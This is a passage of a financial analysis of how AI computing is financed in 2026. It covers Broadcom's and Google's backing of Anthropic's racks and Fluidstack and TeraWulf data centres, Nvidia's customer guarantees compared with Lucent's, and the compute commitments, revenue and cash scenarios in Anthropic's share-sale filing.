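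Adding these sums together could overstate Broadcom's exposure. If Anthropic used the loan to pay rent on racks that Broadcom already supports, Anthropic would owe Broadcom more, but Broadcom would have less rent left to guarantee. The overall exposure is still growing quickly. In June, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone said they wanted to finance more than 20 GW of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first $35 billion deal covered only a little over 1 GW.

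### Five building projects for one tenant

The racks need buildings with power and cooling. Anthropic gets much of this space through Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds and runs clusters of AI chips. Fluidstack rents the buildings from their developers, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the machines.

At each of five sites, a separate project company owns the building and has borrowed against Fluidstack's future rent. Epoch AI lists the debt and the *critical IT load*, which is the power available to the computers themselves:

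| Project | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
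| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc have borrowed over 50 percent more per megawatt than the other three. Their loans may cover a larger share of the cost, or their buildings may cost more. TeraWulf, which owns 51 percent of the Abernathy venture in Texas, expected that site to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025). At those prices, Abernathy's $1.3 billion of debt would pay for 77 to 97 percent of the site.

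Google backs Fluidstack's rent at these sites, on terms that vary by project. At Abernathy, it backs about $1.3 billion of the roughly $9.5 billion in rent that Fluidstack is due to pay over its 25-year commitment. That is only 14 percent of the rent, but it matches the project's debt, so Google has in effect promised that the lenders will be repaid. The developers bear the risk to their own profits.

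### Who pays when something goes wrong at Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner is a campus in New York State where TeraWulf is putting up buildings for Fluidstack. In October 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds secured on the project. They pay 7.75 percent and come due in 2030. Fluidstack's leases run for ten years, with two options to extend by five years each.

**TeraWulf bears the risk of construction delays.** It has promised to pay for finishing the buildings. Fluidstack pays no rent on a building until TeraWulf delivers it, and Google's support for a lease starts only when the lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, a small company with revenue of about $45 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). Interest on the Lake Mariner bonds alone is $62 million a quarter.

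TeraWulf can sell shares if a delay costs more than it has set aside. It raised about $1.04 billion that way in April 2026 at $19 a share, but by early November the price had fallen to $11.70.

**Once a lease has begun, Google is responsible for the rent if Fluidstack defaults.** Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end its involvement by making a termination payment, which goes toward the project's debt. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's lawyers, puts Google's total support at $3.2 billion, again the same as the debt.

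Google's promise applies to Fluidstack's payments, not Anthropic's. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe TeraWulf the rent, and Google would have to step in only if Fluidstack failed to pay. Fluidstack could look for another customer first, but it would struggle to pay rent on this scale without one, so Google would probably have to step in within months of a default by Anthropic.

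**Neither promise removes the risk posed by the repayment date.** Fluidstack's rent over the first ten years totals $6.7 billion, or about $670 million a year. Even if TeraWulf collected that for five full years and had no running costs, it would still owe about $700 million of the $3.2 billion after interest. It will owe more than that in 2030 because the rent starts in stages, so it will have to borrow again. New lenders would have several years of Fluidstack's rent left to rely on. By contrast, CoreWeave's August loan outlasts the average customer contract.

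Google first backed $1.8 billion of rent in exchange for the right to acquire about 41 million TeraWulf shares, or roughly 8 percent of the company, according to Blockworks' *Google involved in BTC miner TeraWulf’s ‘standout’ hosting deal*. When it raised its support to $3.2 billion, its potential stake rose to about 14 percent. The first 41 million shares were worth about $480 million at November's price, before subtracting whatever Google has to pay for them. That would be a high fee for guaranteeing $1.8 billion, but TeraWulf's share price would probably collapse in the same circumstances in which Google had to cover the rent.

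The bonds' 7.75 percent rate is two percentage points above the rate on A2, although Google is at least as strong a backer as Broadcom. Some of the difference may come from market conditions, since investors set the rates eight months apart. Epoch AI attributes the high rate at Lake Mariner partly to the risk of construction delays and partly to the limits on Google's support. A2's investors face much less construction risk because they lend only as finished racks arrive.

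### The Kentucky lease

In July 2026 Anthropic leased a site directly from TeraWulf rather than through Fluidstack. TeraWulf is building three data centers there, at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 MW for computers. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*, which draws on the company's announcement, reported that TeraWulf expects the 20-year lease to bring in about $19 billion. TeraWulf said at the time that a company with an investment-grade rating would support the lease, and in November it announced that this company was Google.

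*TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that TeraWulf planned to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds in December 2026 and add about $1 billion of its own. The total is $15 million per megawatt, well above TeraWulf's estimate for Abernathy a year earlier, although the Kentucky budget also covers the power infrastructure.

If Anthropic paid the rent, it would comfortably cover the debt. The rent averages $950 million a year before running costs, while repaying $5 billion over the 20-year lease at Lake Mariner's interest rate of 7.75 percent would take about $500 million a year. But rent payments begin only as TeraWulf hands over each data hall, from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, so bondholders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, as they do at Lake Mariner. This helps explain why bonds with Google's support still count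 as high yield.

Google's promise could also end early, because it lasts only until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating, Faisal reports. After that, the lenders would rely on Anthropic alone for the rent. They would have better evidence by then that Anthropic could pay, but a rating can fall again, as Oracle's did. If Anthropic gained an investment-grade rating in 2029 and lost it in 2032, the lenders could be left without a strong guarantor, unless the agreement reinstates Google's promise.

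The other condition concerns which chips Anthropic uses. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, examined the form of the agreement that TeraWulf filed with the U.S. securities regulator. During the first six years, Google must keep supporting a lease if its TPUs in that building can use at least half of the electricity set aside for Anthropic's machines. If Anthropic filled most of a building with Nvidia chips, Google might be free to withdraw. Lenders therefore have an interest in Anthropic's choice of chips, and Anthropic has a reason to keep choosing Google's.

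The six-year period is short compared with the lease. On the 20-year repayment schedule above, TeraWulf would still owe about $4.2 billion of the $5 billion when the six years ended. If the bonds come due in less than 20 years, as high-yield bonds usually do, TeraWulf would have to find new lenders at about the time Google's commitment weakened.

### What each group of lenders relies on

| | TPU racks | Lake Mariner | Kentucky |
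|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $3.2 billion | About $5 billion, planned |
| Who owes the rent | Anthropic, for 5 years | Fluidstack, for 10 years | Anthropic, for 20 years |
| Before the rent starts | Lenders pay only as racks arrive | TeraWulf has to finish the buildings | TeraWulf has to finish the buildings |
| Supporter | Broadcom | Google | Google |
| Limits on the support | $29 billion, and nothing for tranche B | $3.2 billion, and nothing until a lease begins | Ends if Anthropic gains an investment-grade rating; depends on the use of TPUs |

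The lenders financing the racks and those financing the buildings have separate collateral and separate backers, but nearly all their income originally comes from Anthropic. According to Apollo's announcement, the first racks are for sites that Fluidstack runs. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to deal with the racks just as Fluidstack was struggling to pay for the buildings that house them.

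Broadcom's loss would then depend partly on Google. Racks are worth most where they already have power and cooling. Google could take over the leases on the buildings and run the TPUs itself, perhaps for its own Gemini models, which would spare Broadcom and the junior investors much of their loss. This is plausible because Google owns part of Anthropic and knows the chips better than anyone. But Google's promises cover only the buildings. At Lake Mariner it could make the termination payment instead, which would help the building's lenders but not the investors who paid for the racks.

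## Nvidia: a chip maker that invests in and guarantees its customers

Nvidia supports the buyers of its chips much as Broadcom supports Anthropic, but for many more companies. It owns shares in AI developers and neoclouds, promises to rent capacity they cannot sell, and backs the leases on their data centers. As of October 25, 2026, its guarantees alone could cost it up to $118 billion. Critics see this as circular financing on the scale of the telecom boom, when equipment makers lent to customers who later went bankrupt.

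### Four kinds of support

| Kind of support | When it costs Nvidia money | Example | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | At once | OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion | Announced as part of OpenAI's share sale |
| Renting unsold capacity | If a neocloud lacks customers | CoreWeave, September 2025 | $6.3 billion | Signed, runs to April 2032 |
| Guaranteeing future value | If a tenant defaults and the property is worth too little | Ohio campus for OpenAI, August 2026 | Up to $105 billion | Signed, takes effect in phases from 2028 |
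| Backing leases | If a cloud company stops paying rent | Several cloud companies, July 2026 | Up to $3.5 billion | Signed |

Only the first kind gives the customer cash. The others make it easier for the customer to borrow from someone else.

In a capacity contract, Nvidia acts as a customer of last resort by guaranteeing payment for a minimum portion of a neocloud's data center. If the neocloud rents out 80 percent of a site, Nvidia might pay for the other 20 percent, which it can use for its own research. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described such deals in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). These promises help only once the terms are final. In Indonesia, the neocloud ZanKore has a $3.1 billion loan that relies on an unfinished capacity contract with Nvidia. Cape Fear Advisors found that the banks behind the loan missed their October target for selling parts of it to other lenders.

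A supplier can also guarantee what its chips will be worth at the end of a loan, as Broadcom has done for Anthropic's lenders. Nvidia's largest guarantee has the same legal form, a residual value guarantee, but The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes it as covering construction, power purchases and transmission lines.

### The Ohio guarantee

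SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, is developing the campus in Piketon, Ohio. OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years, and Nvidia will cover specified losses if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia supplies OpenAI and owns shares in it, and is also investing in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord.

The guarantee covers 4.25 GW of computing power and is capped at $105 billion, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a building and its power infrastructure cost roughly $16 billion per gigawatt. The power purchases probably explain much of the difference.

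In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment to fill it once would cost about $140 billion. If all of that money went to Nvidia at its current gross margin of 75 percent, the company would earn about $105 billion before operating expenses, which is roughly the most it could lose on the guarantee. Nvidia would probably earn less on the first set of machines because other companies supply some of the equipment, but OpenAI may replace the machines several times in 20 years.

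Nvidia does not yet bear most of this risk. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings are ready, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in January 2028. In comments published by Jon Peddie Research, Kress said that the exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent and that Nvidia may choose to support another 3.8 GW. The power plants for the site still need a government funding agreement.

International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing guarantees rose by $9.5 billion in one quarter, to $118 billion. The Ohio cap stayed at $105 billion, so Nvidia's other guarantees grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

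### From $100 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Nvidia's investment of up to $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered a little over a third of the cost of the computing equipment, and OpenAI would have had to find the rest.

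The companies never turned the letter into a binding agreement on those terms. Nvidia had warned its investors in November 2025 that this might happen. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion in its share sale. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that investing the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

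Nvidia (2026) reported spending $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in the six months to July 26, 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. That total is large enough to include the whole OpenAI investment, but the cash flow statement does not list the investments by company.

Much of the $30 billion may never return to Nvidia. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so the money goes first to companies such as Oracle. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, about 47 percent of the rent Oracle collects pays for equipment. At that ratio, $30 billion of rent pays for about $14 billion of equipment, and the rest goes to buildings, electricity, lenders and Oracle's profit.

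### The $500 billion platform and SpaceX's lease

Nvidia's largest financing plan relies mainly on other investors' money. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that six financial firms would help finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure. *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package* (Dina, 2026) names them as Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The firms were still in talks with Nvidia at the time, and Nvidia's results announcement later that month described the plan as "subject to definitive agreements".

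The $500 billion is therefore a goal for future deals, and no single fund holds the money. The deals will probably follow the model Anthropic uses for its TPUs, in which investors own the chips and the customer rents them. It is unclear how much of the risk Nvidia would take.

SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models as well as rockets, has signed a lease of this type. On December 1, 2026, it agreed to rent "GPU pods", groups of the kind of chip that Nvidia makes, from a company managed by an Apollo affiliate. The owner will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment. Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, gives the terms:

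1. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch before the owner buys it. That is $7.7 billion if it takes all the equipment.
2. The owner finances the other 85 percent, up to $43.6 billion.
3. SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of the financed amount each quarter, plus interest at about 8.28 percent a year.

If all the equipment arrived at once, the first quarterly rent payment would be about $3.2 billion. That is equal to about 42 percent of the September-quarter revenue of the SpaceX division that sells computing and AI services, which was $7.56 billion. But the equipment will arrive in batches over time, which spreads out the rent.

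SpaceX's upfront payment of 15 percent gives the lenders more protection than they had agreed to in October. A commitment letter that month set out about $40 billion of principal, to be repaid in twenty quarterly installments, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors notes that the letter did not mention the upfront payment.

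The lenders rely on SpaceX's own investment-grade credit. Four of the six firms in Nvidia's $500 billion plan are in the group behind the lease, but the companies have not made clear whether it is the plan's first deal.

| Arrangement | Amount | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's main lease agreement | Up to $51.3 billion | Signed |
| SpaceX's leases on individual batches | Part of the same $51.3 billion | Due to begin in the first half of 2027, as chips arrive |
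| Nvidia's financing platform | $500 billion | Announced, with final agreements not confirmed |
| Nvidia's payment to Nscale, a British neocloud | $1 billion | Due around November 16, not confirmed |

### When circular financing inflates sales

Suppose a supplier invests 10 in a new company as its only shareholder. The company spends all 10 on the supplier's chips, which cost 2.5 to make, giving the supplier a 75% gross margin, about the same as Nvidia's. In its first-year accounts, the supplier reports sales of 10, a gross profit of 7.5 and shares worth 10, whether or not anyone uses the chips.

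The difference appears over the next four years:

| | Outside users pay | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales | 10 | 10 |
| Payments from outside users | 20 | 0 |
| Customer's running costs | 4 | 0 |
| Cash left for the shareholder | 16 | 0 |
| Supplier's overall gain or loss | +13.5 | −2.5 |

If outside users pay the customer, the supplier has funded a profitable business early, and the customer can buy its next chips with its own money. If nobody pays, the supplier has in effect given its chips away. It still reported sales of 10, and it may not write off its shares in the customer for years. It can hide the problem for longer by investing another 10 each year, which keeps its sales at 10.

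Many real cases fall in between. If outside users paid 8 in total, the customer would have 4 left after running costs. That demand would have justified buying chips worth 4, and the other 6 in sales would be inflated.

A guarantee can have the same effect without the supplier spending any money at first. If a bank lends the customer 10 because the supplier guarantees the loan, the supplier receives real cash for its chips. But if the customer defaults, the supplier has to cover the bank's loss, and so ends up funding its own sale.

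Of Nvidia's two best-known customers, Anthropic can cover its current computing bill from sales, but OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 would pay for at most 72 percent of the computing it had committed to for that year. Investors, including Nvidia, have to cover the rest and OpenAI's other costs, and they are betting that its revenue will catch up.

It is harder to say how much circular financing adds to Nvidia's total sales. The $42.4 billion it spent on shares equaled 24 percent of its revenue in the same six months. Not all of that money came back as sales, because Nvidia also buys shares in companies that are not its customers, and customers spend part of the money on other things. But a dollar invested can also support more than a dollar of sales. A neocloud that can borrow 70 percent of the cost of its chips needs only $3 billion from Nvidia to buy $10 billion of them.

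Nvidia's profit also includes gains on its shares in other companies, which came to $23.7 billion in those six months, or 17 percent of its profit before tax. If investors value one of its customers more highly because the customer has secured more Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports a gain on any shares it holds in that customer as well as a profit on the chips.

### Lucent and the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks, often from their equipment suppliers. Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised customers about $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees by September 2000. That was 24 percent of its annual sales.

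Lucent's deal with Winstar, a young telecom company, shows how such lending can inflate sales. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, much of it for equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend more. A U.S. bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. By fiscal 2002, Lucent's annual sales had fallen from $33.8 billion to $12.3 billion, partly because it had spun off some of its businesses.

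How Nvidia compares depends on which kinds of support count as loans:

| Supplier and date | Support for customers | Amount | Share of the past year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | Loans and guarantees promised | $8.1 billion | 24% |
| Cisco, 2000 | Loans promised | About $2.4 billion | 13% |
| Nortel, 2000 | Customer financing | About $3.1 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | All guarantees, at their maximum | $118 billion | 33% |
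| Nvidia, October 2026 | Guarantees without the Ohio campus | About $13 billion | 4% |
| Nvidia, July 2026 | Shares and other stakes in companies | $94 billion | 31% |

Nvidia's maximum guarantees are larger than Lucent's commitments, even relative to Nvidia's much larger sales. But most of them cannot cost Nvidia anything before 2028, while Lucent's customers were already drawing on its loans in 2000. Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio cover buildings and power, so OpenAI or its suppliers still have to find someone else to finance the chips.

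Nvidia does lend to customers in a simpler way, by letting them pay later. The investor Tunguz calculates that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from 45. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Tunguz attributes the change to non-hyperscaler buyers, who need more help with financing. Nvidia's sales to these buyers grew 25 percent from the previous quarter, compared with 13 percent for hyperscalers.

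The clearest difference from Lucent is that Nvidia can afford to lose far more. Lucent's commitments were several times its annual profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25 and $59.7 billion in the quarter before, which together would cover all its guarantees at their maximum. Nvidia could probably survive losses that would have ruined Lucent, but its size would not help its customers if it stopped supporting them.

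### Nvidia's reply

Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, says that Nvidia will be selective about future financing and that it pays under its guarantees only if partners default. She said in August that the returns on Nvidia's investments in customers would be excellent and that "our risk is limited".

She also said AI developers would account for only about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Many of its other customers do not need its help. But at October's pace, a quarter of Nvidia's sales is about $116 billion a year, more than three times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. Developers pay for the chips through several years of rent, so they do not need to earn that much at once, but someone has to lend them the difference in the meantime.

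After news of Nvidia's OpenAI guarantees emerged in July, the annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent of the insured amount, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. This suggests investors thought the guarantees made Nvidia a riskier borrower, though still a much safer one than Oracle, whose debt cost more than 2 percent to insure in September.

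Kress mainly argues that Nvidia's systems are "fungible and durable", so another customer can use them if one changes its plans. The shortage of 2026 supports this, since even four-year-old chips rented at good prices. If OpenAI alone failed, Nvidia might lose little because others would want OpenAI's computing.

The argument is much weaker if demand falls everywhere. Nvidia's shareholdings would then lose value just as more customers defaulted and fewer companies wanted their chips. Nvidia would still owe money to its suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, or about 18 months of sales at the past year's rate.

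## Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments: what its share-sale filing shows

OpenAI has not published the terms of its computing contracts, but Anthropic disclosed many of its own in October and November 2026, before it first sold shares to the public. An American company planning such a sale files a Form S-1, which describes its finances and risks, and amends it until the sale. The fullest payment schedule is in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10. The purchase and lease obligations in it total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

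### When the money is due

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, the schedule looks like this:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
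| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The average payment rises by about two-thirds after the first year. Much of the money due after 2030 is probably for buildings and power. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic will need new chips to use that power, so its actual spending in the 2030s should be well above $30 billion a year unless the company shrinks.

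Souissi (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir*, counts $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic can cancel or that depends on conditions, which leaves about $715 billion in firm commitments. The cancelable part probably includes Anthropic's contracts to rent computing from SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion. The $900.9 billion total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of purchases that have no fixed price yet, mostly extra TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

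Little of this appears on Anthropic's balance sheet. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

### Why earlier totals were lower

Anthropic left the total blank in its first filing, on October 26, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and counted different things.

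| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of signed deals, plus up to $150 billion for the TPU capacity without a fixed price |
| About $800 billion | October 28 | Probably $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus the $321.4 billion of leases not yet begun in June |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total, including contracts signed after September 30 |
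| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same total, updated |

The first figure comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It includes TPU capacity that Anthropic leaves out of its own total, but it must omit some contracts, because Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases alone in the same filing. The second is a rough total from the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Contracts signed since June probably explain most of the later rise to $895.4 billion.

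Some earlier reports gave a figure of $517 billion, but it is unclear what that covers. In the October filing, the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX total $389.9 billion, and adding $125.2 billion of equipment leases brings that to about $515 billion. The $517 billion may therefore cover only the largest deals.

### What Anthropic owes if capacity is late or idle

Minimum payments under contracts with three cloud companies make up about 31 percent of the total. The dates are from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the amounts include a later increase for Microsoft that Souissi reports.

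| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026–June 2033 | $7.1 billion |
| Total | $278.5 billion | | $34.6 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. For example, if it had bought only $80 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion and get nothing more for it, unless one of the contract's exceptions applied.

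The suppliers earn the money only as they deliver capacity. Microsoft's contract is divided into blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. Otherwise, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A short delay by Google or Amazon would therefore probably postpone some payments but not release Anthropic from the contract.

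Delays can still be expensive for Anthropic, which may have to rent replacement machines at short notice. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

The remaining commitments include $161.2 billion to Broadcom, by Souissi's count, and leases on data centers that other companies are building.

### Sales, profit and cash

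Anthropic's sales have grown quickly enough to pay for its computing so far. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest quarterly results. Subtracting the second-quarter results from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter results.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
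| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion, or about 8 percent of revenue.

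Its net loss for the first half of the year looks far worse, at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of it came from revaluing notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Anthropic's cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against $16.3 billion of revenue, for a gross margin of about 85 percent. Most of the other computing probably went into research and training. Anthropic could cut back on that work if sales fell, but it would still owe its suppliers their minimum payments.

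At the end of September, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed over the next 12 months.

### What the share sale added

Anthropic then raised almost as much again. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Because of strong demand, the company and a few existing shareholders sold 1,127 million at $83. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale at the same price. After bank fees and expenses, the total was about $117.0 billion.

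The public offering raised $81.3 billion before the banks used their option to sell extra shares. That already made it the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17 percent above the offer price, although American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

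All the private buyers were companies in the supply chain for AI computing. Nvidia and Google each bought $10 billion of shares, AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the rest. These purchases, about 22 percent of the money raised, were therefore circular financing. The other 78 percent came through the public offering, so it is better evidence that investors outside the supply chain believe in Anthropic's business.

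Unlike a loan, money from selling shares never has to be repaid. Together with the cash and investments Anthropic held in September, it comes to about $249 billion, or 55 percent of what the company expects to owe under these contracts before the end of 2030. Revenue has to cover the rest, along with salaries and other costs.

### Customers who can leave

Most of those sales are not under long contracts. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace.

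So far, customers have used this freedom to buy more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, so the company does not depend on a handful of buyers. A large customer base offers less protection if a competitor releases a better model or cuts its prices, because many customers could then leave or demand discounts at the same time.

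Fixed computing costs magnify the effect of sales changes on profit. Computing cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. But if third-quarter revenue had been 10 percent lower and the computing bill unchanged, Anthropic would have earned $1.7 billion less, more than its operating profit in its best quarter of 2026.

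Anthropic is trying to narrow the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending for several years. These contracts make future revenue safer but less profitable.

### Two years with revenue a third below plan

Anthropic has not published a yearly revenue plan, but Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that annualized revenue of $65 billion was a third of the company's projection for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion. To reach that from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow about 76 percent a year, or 15 percent a quarter.

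The table below applies that growth to the two years from October 2026. It uses the average payment for the second year, which may be too high if the bills rise steadily toward 2030. Other costs, such as salaries, start at $25 billion, slightly above the third quarter's pace, and rise to $35 billion.

| | Year to September 2027 | Year to September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | $96 billion | $169 billion |
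| Revenue a third below plan | $64 billion | $113 billion |
| Payments under signed contracts | $71 billion | $117 billion |
| Other costs | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| Cash gained or lost on plan | 0 | +$17 billion |
| Cash lost with revenue a third below plan | −$32 billion | −$39 billion |

Covering the shortfall would take $71 billion of the $249 billion over the two years, leaving about $178 billion. Anthropic could pay its bills throughout without borrowing.

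Anthropic could also reduce the losses by ending its SpaceX contracts, which it can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling them could save up to $37 billion in the second year, nearly the whole gap, if the schedule includes their full cost.

Credit from suppliers would be less dependable. Souissi lists $67 billion that Anthropic has not yet drawn: a $42 billion loan from Broadcom to rent its equipment, $15 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google. Amazon releases its money as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, as Anthropic probably would in this case.

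A longer slump would be much more dangerous. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and other costs were the same, Anthropic would lose $28 billion in the first year and $84 billion in the second. It would run out of money in the first half of 2030, with about $449 billion of commitments still due after that year. Without the share sale, it would run out before the end of 2028. In practice, Anthropic would cut staff and cancel what it could long before it ran out of money, but it could not easily cut the minimum payments.

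### Why commit so early?

Anthropic's first reason is that computing is scarce. It told investors that the market for computing is "intensely competitive", and that its cloud suppliers might put their own needs first because they also develop AI. It has started a program called Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on these suppliers. Partners provide the sites and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the equipment.

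Price is another reason. Anthropic says computing on short contracts currently costs "significantly more" than comparable computing on its multi-year ones. At the Cape Fear Advisors rates given earlier, contracts of three to six months cost roughly two to four times as much as those of five years or more. At those rates, the capacity that Anthropic bought on short contracts for $5.0 billion in the third quarter would have cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion on long ones. The savings would have turned its operating loss into a profit of $2 billion to $3 billion.

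A developer can therefore gain from reserving capacity that it may not need. If a reserved megawatt costs $12 million a year and one rented at short notice costs $40 million, reserving is cheaper whenever the chance of needing it is above 30 percent. But the long contract lasts at least five years, and the shortage may end sooner. If short-term prices fell to $15 million, reserving would be cheaper only if the chance were above 80 percent.

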